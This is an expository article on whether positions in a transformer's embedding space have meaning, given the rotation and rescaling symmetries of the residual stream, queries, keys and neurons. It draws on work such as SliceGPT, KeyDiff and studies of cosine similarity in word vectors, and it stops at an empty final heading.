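# Do positions in a transformer's embedding space mean anything, given that the space can be rotated?

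## Vectors in a transformer and the question of what their positions mean

The transformer is the standard neural network design for large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. A transformer represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper and three specify a point in a room, so a longer list can be thought of as a point in a space with many dimensions. People who work with language models call this the embedding space, and they often say that positions in it have meaning, such as that "cat" lies near "dog" and far from "invoice".

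A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has those weights can rotate the whole embedding space about its origin and change the weights to match. The new model gives the same output as the old one for every input, although practically every number in every vector is different. So if positions mean anything, their meaning has to lie in something that the rotation doesn't change.

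### Words as points on a map

The idea of representing words as points is older than neural language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to Osgood and colleagues, who in 1957 described words by three scores: valence (how pleasant the thing is), arousal (how strong an emotion it provokes) and dominance (how much control it exerts). "Heartbreak" is the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) and "courageous" is (8.0, 5.5, 7.4). A reader can understand each number without looking at the other two. For example, the 2.5 means that heartbreak is unpleasant.

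Word vectors can also come from counting how often every other word in the vocabulary occurs within a few places of a given word. This method builds on the idea, proposed by linguists in the 1950s, that words with similar neighbours have similar meanings. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times, near "strawberry" 60 times and near "digital" 5 times. The vectors are now as long as the vocabulary, but each coordinate still has a label, such as the "pie" count or the "computer" count.

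Learned vectors, such as those of the word2vec algorithm, are much shorter than the rows of a count table, and their individual numbers have no labels. Training adjusts all 200 or so numbers together, and nobody decides in advance what each one is for. Only the nearness of words to each other is still meaningful. In one set of word2vec vectors, the closest neighbours of "sweet" include "honey", "candy", "juice" and "chocolate". After a count table is rotated, the "cherry" row no longer holds counts of anything in particular. Rotating the word2vec vectors removes no labels, and "honey" stays exactly as close to "sweet" as before. The vectors in a transformer are also unlabelled.

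### What a transformer does with a vector

A transformer begins by looking up a vector, called the token embedding, for each token of its input. The model stores these vectors in a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small models with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers per vector, so each model's embedding matrix has about 38.6 million entries.

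A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so it cannot by itself capture a meaning that depends on context. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a chicken that did not cross the road because "it" was too tired, or because "it" was too wide. The word refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, so the model has to build a different vector for each.

At every token position, a transformer maintains a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (together with information about the token's place in the text, in some models). Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, prefer "residual stream" to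 the looser "embedding" for these vectors, partly because the stream at one position often contains information about other tokens in the text.

The layers get their input from the stream through matrices, which researchers say "read" from it. Each row of a reading matrix is a list of weights as long as the stream vector. The dot product of the row and the stream vector, calculated by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results, is a single number. In an MLP layer, which works on each token position separately, a fixed nonlinear function turns that number into the activation of one neuron. A second matrix then "writes" to the stream by turning the neurons' activations into a vector of the same length as the stream vector, which the layer adds to the stream.

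Attention layers move information between positions. In each layer, three reading matrices produce a query, a key and a value at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key, divided by the square root of their number of dimensions, is a score for how strongly the first position should draw on the second. The layer averages the values with weights based on these scores, and an output matrix writes the average back into the stream. A normalisation step usually rescales the vector before each layer reads it.

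The model uses a vector called an unembedding to score each token at the output. Some models reuse the token embeddings as unembeddings, while others learn a separate set. The dot product of a token's unembedding with the final state of the stream is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

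The vectors in the stream affect the output through dot products with weights. The model doesn't compute the straight-line distance between two tokens in any of these steps. A token can have the highest logit without being the closest to the final vector. If the final vector is (1, 0) and two tokens have unembeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0), the first is at distance 0 and has a logit of 1, while the second is at distance 2 and has a logit of 3.

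### One rotation, worked by hand

Discussions of embedding space often use the dot product, cosine and Euclidean distance. Cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Cosine is the usual measure of similarity between word vectors. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points.

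In a toy model with only two dimensions, the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dog" is (0.8, 0.6). A neuron that reads from this space with the weights *w* = (2, 1) computes 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 for cat and 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 for dog. The dot product of cat with dog is 0.8, and since both vectors have length 1, their cosine is also 0.8.

Now turn everything by 90 degrees anticlockwise, which sends any point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*).

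| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| reading weights *w* | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| dot product of *w* and cat | 2 | 2 |
| dot product of *w* and dog | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| cosine of cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| distance from cat to dog | 0.63 | 0.63 |

All six coordinates have changed, but the neuron receives the same input as before, so its activation is the same. If its output weights get the same quarter turn, its contribution also turns to match the rest of the space.

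The same vectors can illustrate the model's output. Suppose (2, 1) is the final state of the residual stream and the other two vectors are the unembeddings of "cat" and "dog". The logits are then 2 and 2.2. If these were the only two tokens, softmax would give "cat" a probability of 45 percent and "dog" 55 percent, both before and after the rotation.

The rotation has to include the weights. If someone rotates the vectors for cat and dog but leaves *w* at (2, 1), the neuron gets 1 for cat and −0.4 for dog. The order of the two values has flipped, so this is a different model.

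The same is true for any angle and any number of dimensions. A rotation multiplies each vector by a matrix *R* whose transpose undoes it, so *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity. (Such a matrix is called orthogonal, a definition that also includes reflections.) The dot product of *Rw* with *Rx* is *w*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*Rx*, which simplifies to *w*ᵀ*x*, the dot product of *w* with *x*. Rotation therefore also preserves lengths, cosines and distances, since they are all calculated from dot products.

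### "No privileged basis"

The question entered research on the inner workings of language models largely through a 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They observed that every layer reads from the residual stream and writes to it through unconstrained linear maps. They concluded that the stream has no "privileged basis", so rotating it, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would not change the model's behavior. A basis is a set of coordinate axes, and it is privileged when something about the architecture encourages the network's learned features to line up with those axes.

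Other vectors in the same network do have a privileged basis by this definition. The clearest case is the list of neuron activations inside an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves dog unchanged at (0.8, 0.6) but changes the rotated dog from (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), so rotating before ReLU gives a different result from rotating after it. Elhage and colleagues concluded that it makes sense to study an individual neuron, but not an individual coordinate of the residual stream or of a query, key or value.

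Their framework dealt with toy transformers of at most two layers, without MLP layers in most of the analysis and without the normalisation step, which left open how well the claim would hold in a real model. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested it on a trained model whose stream had 1,280 dimensions and whose normalisation step had been altered so that it did not depend on the axes. They multiplied the model's matrices by a random rotation or its inverse. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by much less than the difference between two models trained from different random starting points.

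This shows that the rotated model is as good as the original, but the original's axes were not entirely arbitrary. In the same experiments, some coordinates of trained models held unusually large values, which the researchers provisionally attribute to the training algorithm. *ARO* (2026) explains that the symmetry is exact only if the same rotation is applied to the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix, and that whether an architecture allows this depends on details such as its normalisation step.

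### Four things "positions have meaning" can say

The sentence "positions in embedding space have meaning" can express at least four claims, and the rotation does not bear on them equally.

One possible claim is that a single coordinate means something, for instance that the 417th number in the stream measures how animal-like a token is. This was true of Osgood's scores by construction. For a transformer, this claim is the most vulnerable to the rotation argument. In the toy example, the rotation changes cat's first coordinate from 1 to 0 and dog's from 0.8 to −0.6, and the model does exactly what it did before. A fact about coordinate 417 would therefore apply to one of infinitely many equivalent copies of the model. It could still be interesting if training reliably produced that copy, but the reason would have to come from training and not from what the model computes.

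The claim that positions mean something can also mean that the angles and distances between vectors are meaningful. This is the idea behind the map of meaning, and rotation leaves these angles and distances unchanged, as the example with a cosine of 0.8 shows. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah describe a broader freedom than the 2021 framework does. They allow any invertible linear transformation, which can change angles by stretching the space. Even a cosine that stayed the same under every permitted transformation might not track meaning, so whether nearby vectors have similar meanings has to be measured.

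A third version concerns directions, or subspaces, which are the flat regions that several directions span. A direction's coordinates change when the space is rotated, as when (2, 1) became (−1, 2), but we can instead identify the direction by what it does, such as "the direction this neuron reads". A direction identified this way rotates with everything else. Much of what Elhage and colleagues say about the stream is of this kind. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer, reads and writes through a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Two heads can use separate subspaces and not interfere, and what a layer writes into a subspace stays there until a later layer removes it. These statements are true in the rotated model if they are true in the original, because they don't mention axes.

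In the last version, a vector's meaning is its effect on the model's output. Oskin starts from the unembedding. Its vectors supply directions that matter in a space whose axes are otherwise arbitrary, because any part of the final vector at right angles to all of them has no influence on the prediction. In practice, a direction's influence is probably a matter of degree, since 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions are likely to leave few or no directions at right angles to all of them.

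The accompanying experiment rotates part of a model without compensating in the weights. Oskin turned the attention values of five trained models by 10 degrees towards the directions that the unembedding uses. This damaged next-token prediction 64 times as much, on average, as turning them by 10 degrees in a random direction (the range was 38 to 82 across the five models). The models are small, at about 125 million parameters, and the ratio falls to 16 when the turn is 40 degrees, so the exact figure may not hold for other models or angles. But the two rotations were the same size, so measuring how far the vectors moved would not have distinguished them.

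Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A list of neighbours such as "honey" and "candy" for "sweet" supports the claim about angles and distances, but not the claim that any single coordinate stands for sweetness. An experiment in which shifting the residual stream along some direction changes the output supports the claim about effects, but the result would be the same in a model where "honey" and "sweet" were far apart.

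## Which changes of coordinates leave a transformer's outputs unchanged

The quarter turn in the toy example worked because the neuron's weights turned along with the vectors. A full-size transformer has dozens of layers, with a normalisation step before each, so a proof has to follow the rotation through all of them. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) contains the proof that later work on rotated models usually cites. It applies to transformers that use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Models that use the older LayerNorm need one extra step.

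### Following a rotation through the network

Let *x* be the residual stream at one token position and let *R* be any rotation, in the broad sense that includes reflections. The rotated model has these weights:

- Each token embedding *e* becomes *Re*. If the model adds position vectors to the stream, they rotate too.
- Each reading matrix *A* becomes *AR*ᵀ.
- Each writing matrix *B* becomes *RB*, and each bias *b* (a fixed vector that a layer adds to what it writes) becomes *Rb*.
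- The unembedding matrix *U* becomes *UR*ᵀ.

Biases that a layer adds after reading, on the way to its queries or neurons, stay as they are.

The proof shows that the new model's stream is *R* times the original stream at every depth, and that the logits are equal. This is true at the start, because the stream begins as *Re* instead of *e*. The norm comes next. *GLF-Q* (2026), which applies the same rules to a transformer for images, writes it with the small constant ε that prevents division by zero:

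RMSNorm(*x*) = *x* / √(‖*x*‖²/*d* + ε)

Here ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* and *d* is the number of coordinates. A rotation doesn't change the length, so the denominator is the same for *Rx* as for *x*, and RMSNorm(*Rx*) equals *R* times RMSNorm(*x*). For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and dividing that by its length gives (−0.8, 0.6), which is the quarter turn of (0.6, 0.8). (Dividing by the root mean square differs from this only by a factor of √*d*.)

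The layer then reads the normalised vector *n*. In the rotated model this gives *AR*ᵀ*Rn* = *An*, so the queries, keys, values and neuron inputs are the same as before. The nonlinear functions inside the layer never receive a rotated vector, so it doesn't matter that ReLU and rotation don't commute.

If the original layer writes *z*, the rotated layer writes *Rz*. Adding this to the stream gives *Rx* + *Rz* = *R*(*x* + *z*), so the next layer also receives *R* times the original stream, and the same steps apply. At the output, *UR*ᵀ*Rn* = *Un*, so the logits match.

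All the layers have to share one rotation, as *ARO* points out, because each layer adds its output to the stream. Suppose the stream is (1, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), giving (1, 1). If the layer's output gets a quarter turn but the stream does not, the layer adds (−1, 0) instead and the sum is (0, 0), from which no later matrix can recover (1, 1).

The norm also rules out most changes that aren't rotations. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 2 makes (3, 4) about 1.44 times as long but (4, 3) about 1.71 times as long, so the norm would divide the two vectors by different extra factors. A reading matrix can undo the stretch, but not a factor that varies from one vector to the next. So the whole stream of a model with RMSNorm does not allow every invertible linear change, the broader freedom that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah describe, even though the softmax output alone would.

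### Gains, means and overall scale

Few language models use RMSNorm in this bare form. After the division, the norm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called its gain. Gains can differ between axes, so rotating a vector before this step can give a different result from rotating it afterwards. With gains of 2 and 1, the normalised vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8), and a quarter turn then gives (−0.8, 1.2). If the quarter turn comes first, the gains act on (−0.8, 0.6) and produce (−1.6, 0.6).

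To keep the gains from interfering with rotation, we can move them into the next matrix, *A*. If *n* is the normalized vector and Γ is a matrix with the gains on its diagonal, the layer computes *A*(Γ*n*), which equals (*A*Γ)*n*. We can therefore replace *A* with *A*Γ, set all the gains to 1 and then rotate. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running rotated language models with 4-bit numbers, moves the gains in this way before it applies a rotation. This doesn't change the stream itself, because the gains act only on the copy that a layer reads.

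Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this all-ones direction as the obstacle to rotation. Rotating before subtracting the mean can give a different result from rotating afterward. For example, subtracting the mean from (3, 4) gives (−0.5, 0.5), and a quarter turn then gives (−0.5, −0.5). Turning first gives (−4, 3), and subtracting the mean then gives (−3.5, 3.5).

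Ashkboos and colleagues get around this by subtracting the mean earlier. The subtraction is linear, so they can build it into the embeddings and everything that writes to the stream. The stream's coordinates then always average to zero, which reduces LayerNorm to RMSNorm with gains, plus a learned offset that fits into the next layer's biases. Unlike folding the gains, this step changes the stream vectors, but it removes only a component that had no effect on any layer's computation in the original model. The cosine between two raw stream vectors in a LayerNorm model therefore depends partly on a direction that has no effect on the output.

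The overall scale of the stream is also arbitrary. Multiplying the embeddings and everything the layers write by the same positive number *c* turns *x* into *cx* at every depth, and the norm divides the *c* out. The constant ε in the norm makes this cancellation slightly inexact. If the mean square of the coordinates is 1 and ε is 0.00001, doubling the stream changes the normalised vector by about four parts in a million. Multiplying ε by *c*² removes this difference.

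*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) shows that the scale can even vary with depth, if the network can multiply the skip path (the stream's direct route past a layer) by an extra number. An ordinary transformer has no place for that number, so the rescaled network computes the same function with a slightly different architecture. Mazaheri doubled the stream of Qwen3.5-9B from layer 20 onwards. In 32-bit arithmetic, no logit moved by more than 0.000014, while an average derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at layer 19 doubled, as the algebra predicts. In the less precise bf16 format, accumulated rounding made the same construction drift by about 3 percent. The growth of the stream's length with depth is therefore a fact about the model only if the architecture is held fixed. A rotation that varied with depth would similarly need an extra matrix on the skip path.

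Rotation keeps the embeddings and unembeddings equal in models that use the same vectors for both, because each embedding *e* becomes *Re* and each unembedding *u* becomes *Ru*. Folding the gains usually makes the two sets differ, because only the unembeddings absorb the gains of the final norm. The folded model then has to store two separate matrices, although its outputs are the same. Rescaling the stream also makes the two sets differ, because it multiplies the embeddings by *c* but must leave the unembeddings unchanged. Multiplying the unembeddings by *c* too would make every logit *c* times as large.

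### If the gains stay where they are

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that the only rotations that leave a typical RMSNorm model's outputs unchanged are signed permutations, which reorder the axes and reverse the direction of any number of them. The theorem requires the new model to keep its gains as a list, with one number per coordinate, which is why the result seems to contradict the claim that the space can be rotated freely.

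After a rotation *R*, the norm has to apply the matrix *R*Γ*R*ᵀ instead of Γ. A list of gains can do this only if the matrix is diagonal. The quarter turn in the example above keeps it diagonal. It changes the gains from (2, 1) to (1, 2), and applying these to (−0.8, 0.6) gives the required (−0.8, 1.2). An eighth of a turn gives the matrix with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which no list of gains can reproduce because it mixes the coordinates.

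Two coordinates could still rotate into each other if their gains were equal in every norm applied to the stream. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public models from the Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Individual norms had ties involving up to 345 coordinates, but no pair was tied in every norm. The theorem leaves less freedom for LayerNorm models. It allows any reordering of the axes but only one sign flip, applied to all coordinates together, because flipping only some of the signs changes the mean.

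Both results are correct. A model with explicit gains has the same stream and outputs as its folded version, and the folded version allows every rotation. Folding the original model and then rotating it therefore leaves its outputs unchanged. The full set of rotations is the right test of whether a feature of the stream is a fact about the function the model computes. Sweeney's smaller set matters for moving something tied to individual coordinates between two copies of a model without converting the file format.

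Sweeney demonstrates this with a LoRA adapter, a small set of weight changes from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of sentences. The model's accuracy with the adapter was 0.945. It was 0.944 after Sweeney reordered the model's axes, flipped signs, and transformed the adapter to match. When Sweeney applied the reordering but not the sign flips to the adapter, accuracy fell to 0.523, no better than without the adapter.

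### Checking the algebra on real models

Computers round every multiplication, so a change that leaves the outputs identical on paper can shift them very slightly in practice. Sweeney applied random relabelings to seven models in 32-bit arithmetic, using signed permutations for models with RMSNorm and plain permutations for those with LayerNorm. No logit moved by more than about 0.00013. Changes that are not symmetries had much larger effects. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved the logits by up to 105.8, and leaving the written biases untransformed in TinyLlama moved them by up to 10.1.

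Signed permutations are a very limited kind of rotation, but the 2023 experiment at Anthropic applied a random rotation to the whole stream, and the loss barely changed. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, reduces the same check to a few lines of code that multiply a hidden vector by a random rotation, multiply the next matrix by the rotation's inverse, and confirm that the output is the same.

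Han also rotated hidden vectors from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B and measured how much they changed. The sum of the squared differences between the original and rotated vectors rose to about 700,000. Two measures that compare only the dot products among the vectors of different inputs showed no difference, to machine precision. Some forms of distillation train a student model to imitate another model's hidden vectors. Han argues that a loss based on coordinate differences is a poor target for this because it penalises the student for a rotation that its later weights could compensate for.

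If the later weights do not absorb the rotation, the model's function changes, as it did in Oskin's experiment with rotated attention values.

### Queries, keys, values and neurons

The vectors inside a layer have their own symmetries. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) use "reading point" to mean the place in the network where a researcher takes a vector. They argue that a quantity calculated from the vectors at a reading point is a property of the model's function only if every function-preserving change there leaves the quantity the same. Rotating the stream does not affect queries and keys, as the proof showed, but other function-preserving changes do.

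An attention head uses its queries and keys only through their dot products. If every query *q* becomes Λ*q*, for any invertible matrix Λ, and every key *k* becomes (Λ⁻¹)ᵀ*k*, the dot product *q*ᵀ*k* is unchanged. Both matrices can be multiplied into the head's query and key weights. Λ can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it, and each head can have its own Λ. This change can also be combined with a rotation of the residual stream. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) rotates the stream and separately rotates the queries and keys of each block, and proves that neither rotation changes the attention scores.

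Values have the same freedom. The head averages them and multiplies the result by its output matrix, so a change to the output matrix can undo any invertible matrix applied to the values. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, conclude that what a head does depends only on the product of its query and key matrices and the product of its value and output matrices.

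Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which limits the changes of coordinates that can be made to queries and keys without changing the outputs. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. A change of coordinates has to commute with all these rotations. Yao and colleagues prove that when the speeds are all different, the remaining changes rotate and rescale each pair separately. Within a pair, the queries and keys rotate by the same angle, and the queries are divided by whatever factor multiplies the keys.

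Neurons allow far fewer changes, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, Theus and colleagues list only reordering the neurons. ReLU also allows rescaling. If a neuron's input is multiplied by a positive number, its activation is multiplied by the same number, and dividing the neuron's weights in the writing matrix by that number cancels the change. Models such as Llama use a gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies the output of a nonlinear function by a second number, which is a linear function of the stream. This second number can be multiplied by any non-zero factor, including a negative one, if the neuron's weights in the writing matrix are divided by the same factor.

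| Reading point | Changes that leave every output the same | Something that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with gains folded | One rotation shared by all layers, and one positive rescaling | Angles between stream vectors |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with explicit gains | Reordering the axes and flipping their signs | The absolute values of the coordinates, in some order |
| Queries and keys, without RoPE | Any invertible matrix for each head's queries, and its inverse transpose for the keys | Dot product of a query with a key |
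| Queries and keys, with RoPE | A separate rotation and rescaling of each coordinate pair | Each pair's contribution to that dot product |
| Values | Any invertible matrix for each head, undone in the output matrix | What the head writes to the stream |
| MLP neurons with GELU | Reordering | The activation of each neuron |
| MLP neurons with ReLU | Reordering, and positive rescaling of each neuron | Which inputs activate a neuron |
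| Gated MLP neurons | Reordering, and non-zero rescaling of the number that the gate multiplies | The activation of each gate |

Two transformers can compute the same function with different numbers of neurons or heads. Theus and colleagues show that you can split one ReLU neuron into two that share its output in any proportion, and that you can split an attention head the same way.

Coordinate changes to a head's queries, keys or values that leave the outputs unchanged don't affect which subspace of the residual stream the head reads from. Two heads that read from the same subspace therefore still do so after the change, but the angle between two vectors inside a head may change.

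### Why the cosine between two keys is not a fact about the function

Suppose a head has two keys, (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every key by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every query by 3, the keys become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. A query at (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), and its dot products with the two keys are 4 and 2 both before and after the change. The head therefore distributes its attention exactly as before, although the two keys now point in similar directions.

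This matters for methods that use the geometry of keys. A model generating a long text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this cache can outgrow the available memory. *KeyDiff* (2025) averages the keys in the cache, calculates each key's cosine with that average, and keeps only the tokens with the lowest cosines, which preserves a varied set of keys. Because it doesn't use the attention weights, it works with fast attention code that never stores them.

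Suppose the cache holds two keys, (2, 0) and (0, 1), and has room for one. Their average is (1, 0.5), and their cosine similarities to it are 0.89 and 0.45, so KeyDiff discards the first key. Dividing the first coordinate of every key by 4 and multiplying the first coordinate of every query by 4 leaves all the attention scores unchanged. But the keys become (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), their average becomes (0.25, 0.5), and the cosine similarities become 0.45 and 0.89, so KeyDiff discards the second key instead. The example still works in a model with RoPE, provided the two coordinates belong to different pairs.

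Yao and colleagues use KeyDiff as a case study and make this argument in general form. They don't dispute that the method works. Their objection is to explaining its success by the cosines, lengths and principal directions of keys, all of which can change while the model's function stays the same. They suggest replacing the cosine with this distance between two keys:

*d*(*k*₁, *k*₂)² = average over queries of (*q*ᵀ*k*₁ − *q*ᵀ*k*₂)²

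This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces another. It depends only on dot products between queries and keys, so it is the same in equivalent copies of a model. If the queries were spread equally in all directions, it would be proportional to the ordinary squared distance between keys. For keys of equal length, it would then rank pairs by similarity in the same order as their cosines.

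A trained model has one particular set of weights, so its keys do have definite cosines. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they regard such a cosine as a fact about those weights and the procedure that produced them. A more general claim would require showing that the geometry is stable across training runs. KeyDiff's success may mean that training tends to produce keys with useful cosines, a tendency that the symmetry neither predicts nor rules out.

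### Pruning models and tracing their ancestry

Ashkboos and colleagues worked out the rotation proof to make models smaller. SliceGPT runs text through a model, finds the directions in which the stream varies most, and rotates the stream so that its axes follow those directions, from most variation to least. This rotation leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The method then deletes the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices, which loses information only in directions where the stream varied little. SliceGPT removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and OPT 66B while keeping 99 percent of their performance on tasks they had not been trained for, while the smaller Phi-2 kept 90 percent. On consumer graphics cards, the sliced Llama 2 70B needed 64 percent of the original's total compute.

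SliceGPT calculates a separate rotation for each layer, so it needs the extra matrices on the skip path. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) treats SliceGPT as a special case and searches for rotations that make the weight matrices easy to replace with compact, structured ones.

The same freedom makes it harder to tell whether one model is a copy of another. A company could fine-tune a published model, then rotate the stream and reorder the neurons so that the weights no longer resemble the originals. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that compare two models' weights to decide whether the models began from independent random starting points.

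Their simpler test pairs each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other and checks whether paired neurons have the same position in both models. Reordering one model's neurons defeats this test. The robust version pairs the neurons of a gated MLP twice, once by the inputs to their gates and once by the numbers that the gates multiply, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Reordering changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. Rotating the stream changes neither pairing, because both sets of numbers are computed from the stream and, as the proof shows, are the same in the rotated model.

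Zhu and colleagues tried the robust test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. It gave values close to zero for all 69 related pairs and values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 independent pairs, as a valid statistical test should. Because they couldn't list every weight change that preserves a model's output, they also replaced MLP layers of a fine-tuned Llama 2, one at a time, with wider layers trained from scratch to reproduce their outputs. The test still detected the relationship in all 32 cases.

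Comparing the models' predictions was much less reliable. CodeLlama is a fine-tuned Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of the original Llama did, which Meta had trained separately.

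## Whether angles and distances survive

Rotation keeps every angle and distance, so "honey" stays close to "sweet". But there is a separate reason to doubt that this closeness is meaningful. A model's output depends on its final hidden vectors only through their dot products with the unembeddings, and a change that stretches the space can preserve all those dot products while altering the angles.

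### Stretching the space without changing a score

The toy model has the vectors (1, 0) for cat and (0.8, 0.6) for dog, and the weights *w* = (2, 1). Suppose someone multiplies the second coordinates of cat and dog by 3 and divides the second coordinate of *w* by 3.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 1.8) |
| *w* | (2, 1) | (2, 1/3) |
| dot product of *w* and cat | 2 | 2 |
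| dot product of *w* and dog | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| cosine of cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| distance from cat to dog | 0.63 | 1.81 |

A neuron with the weights *w* still receives the same inputs. If *w* is instead the final state of the residual stream, and the other two vectors are the unembeddings of "cat" and "dog", the model still gives "cat" a probability of 45 percent and "dog" 55 percent. But the cosine between those two vectors has fallen by about half, and the distance between them has nearly tripled.

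This is the freedom that the queries and keys of an attention head have without RoPE. Any invertible matrix *A* can multiply the vectors on one side if its inverse transpose multiplies those on the other, and such a change is called a general linear change. (The inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself, which is why both sides could turn together in the earlier example.)

Adding the same vector to every unembedding also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it adds the same number to every logit and softmax cancels it. If we add (0, −0.6) to the original unembeddings, they become (1, −0.6) and (0.8, 0). The logits fall to 1.4 and 1.6 and the probabilities stay at 45 and 55 percent, but the cosine between the unembeddings rises from 0.8 to 0.86.

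### Word vectors and film recommendations

This problem is older than large language models. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, pointed out that word2vec, GloVe and latent semantic analysis all learn two sets of vectors, one for words and one for the contexts they occur in. The training objective depends only on the product of the two sets, so any invertible linear change to one set gives an equally good solution if it is undone in the other. Most of these changes alter the cosines between word vectors, yet researchers compare methods by checking those cosines against human ratings of similarity.

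Carrington and colleagues count the degrees of freedom that the training objective leaves undetermined. An invertible matrix for *d*-dimensional vectors has *d*² free parameters. Rotations account for *d*(*d* − 1)/2 of them and overall scale for one more, and neither affects cosines. The remaining *d*(*d* + 1)/2 − 1 parameters can change cosines. For 300-dimensional word vectors, that gives 45,149 independent ways to change the cosines without making the vectors any worse at the task they were trained on.

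They also multiplied published GloVe and word2vec vectors by random stretching matrices, 1,000 times for each kind of matrix, and scored every version against two sets of human ratings. The scores varied substantially. The original GloVe vectors scored near the top of the range, although some random versions did better. This suggests that training produced more useful cosines than a random choice among equivalent solutions would, at least for the random matrices they tried.

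A search for the best stretch raised the correlation with one set of ratings from 0.60 to 0.68 for GloVe and from 0.70 to 0.80 for word2vec. These gains are weak evidence of better vectors, because the search adjusted 300 numbers to fit 353 word pairs and the scores come from those same pairs. Carrington and colleagues say that a practical version would need cross-validation.

The best-known warning comes from research on recommender systems. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each item (a film, for example) a vector and predicts what a user will choose from the dot product. Training normally includes a penalty that keeps the learned numbers small. If the penalty applies only to the predictions, multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by some factor and dividing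 the same coordinate of every item vector by it changes neither the predictions nor the penalty.

Steck and colleagues work out an extreme case in which the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items. One permitted rescaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself. Other rescalings give quite different cosines, but the model's recommendations are the same under every permitted rescaling. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and learned 50-dimensional vectors from the data. Three ordinary rescalings of one solution gave visibly different patterns of item similarity.

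Penalising the squared lengths of the user vectors and the item vectors separately removes this freedom. The numbers 4 and 1 have the same product as 2 and 2, but their squares add up to 17 instead of 8, so the penalty is smaller for the balanced pair. Rotations keep every length, so they leave the penalty unchanged. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect for word2vec. The word2vec likelihood stays the same under any invertible matrix, and a penalty on squared lengths reduces this freedom to rotations. Removing the rotations too requires fixing as many context vectors in advance as there are dimensions.

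So a part of training unrelated to similarity can determine the cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because different layers often have different penalties, but their analysis covers only linear models.

### What equal outputs guarantee

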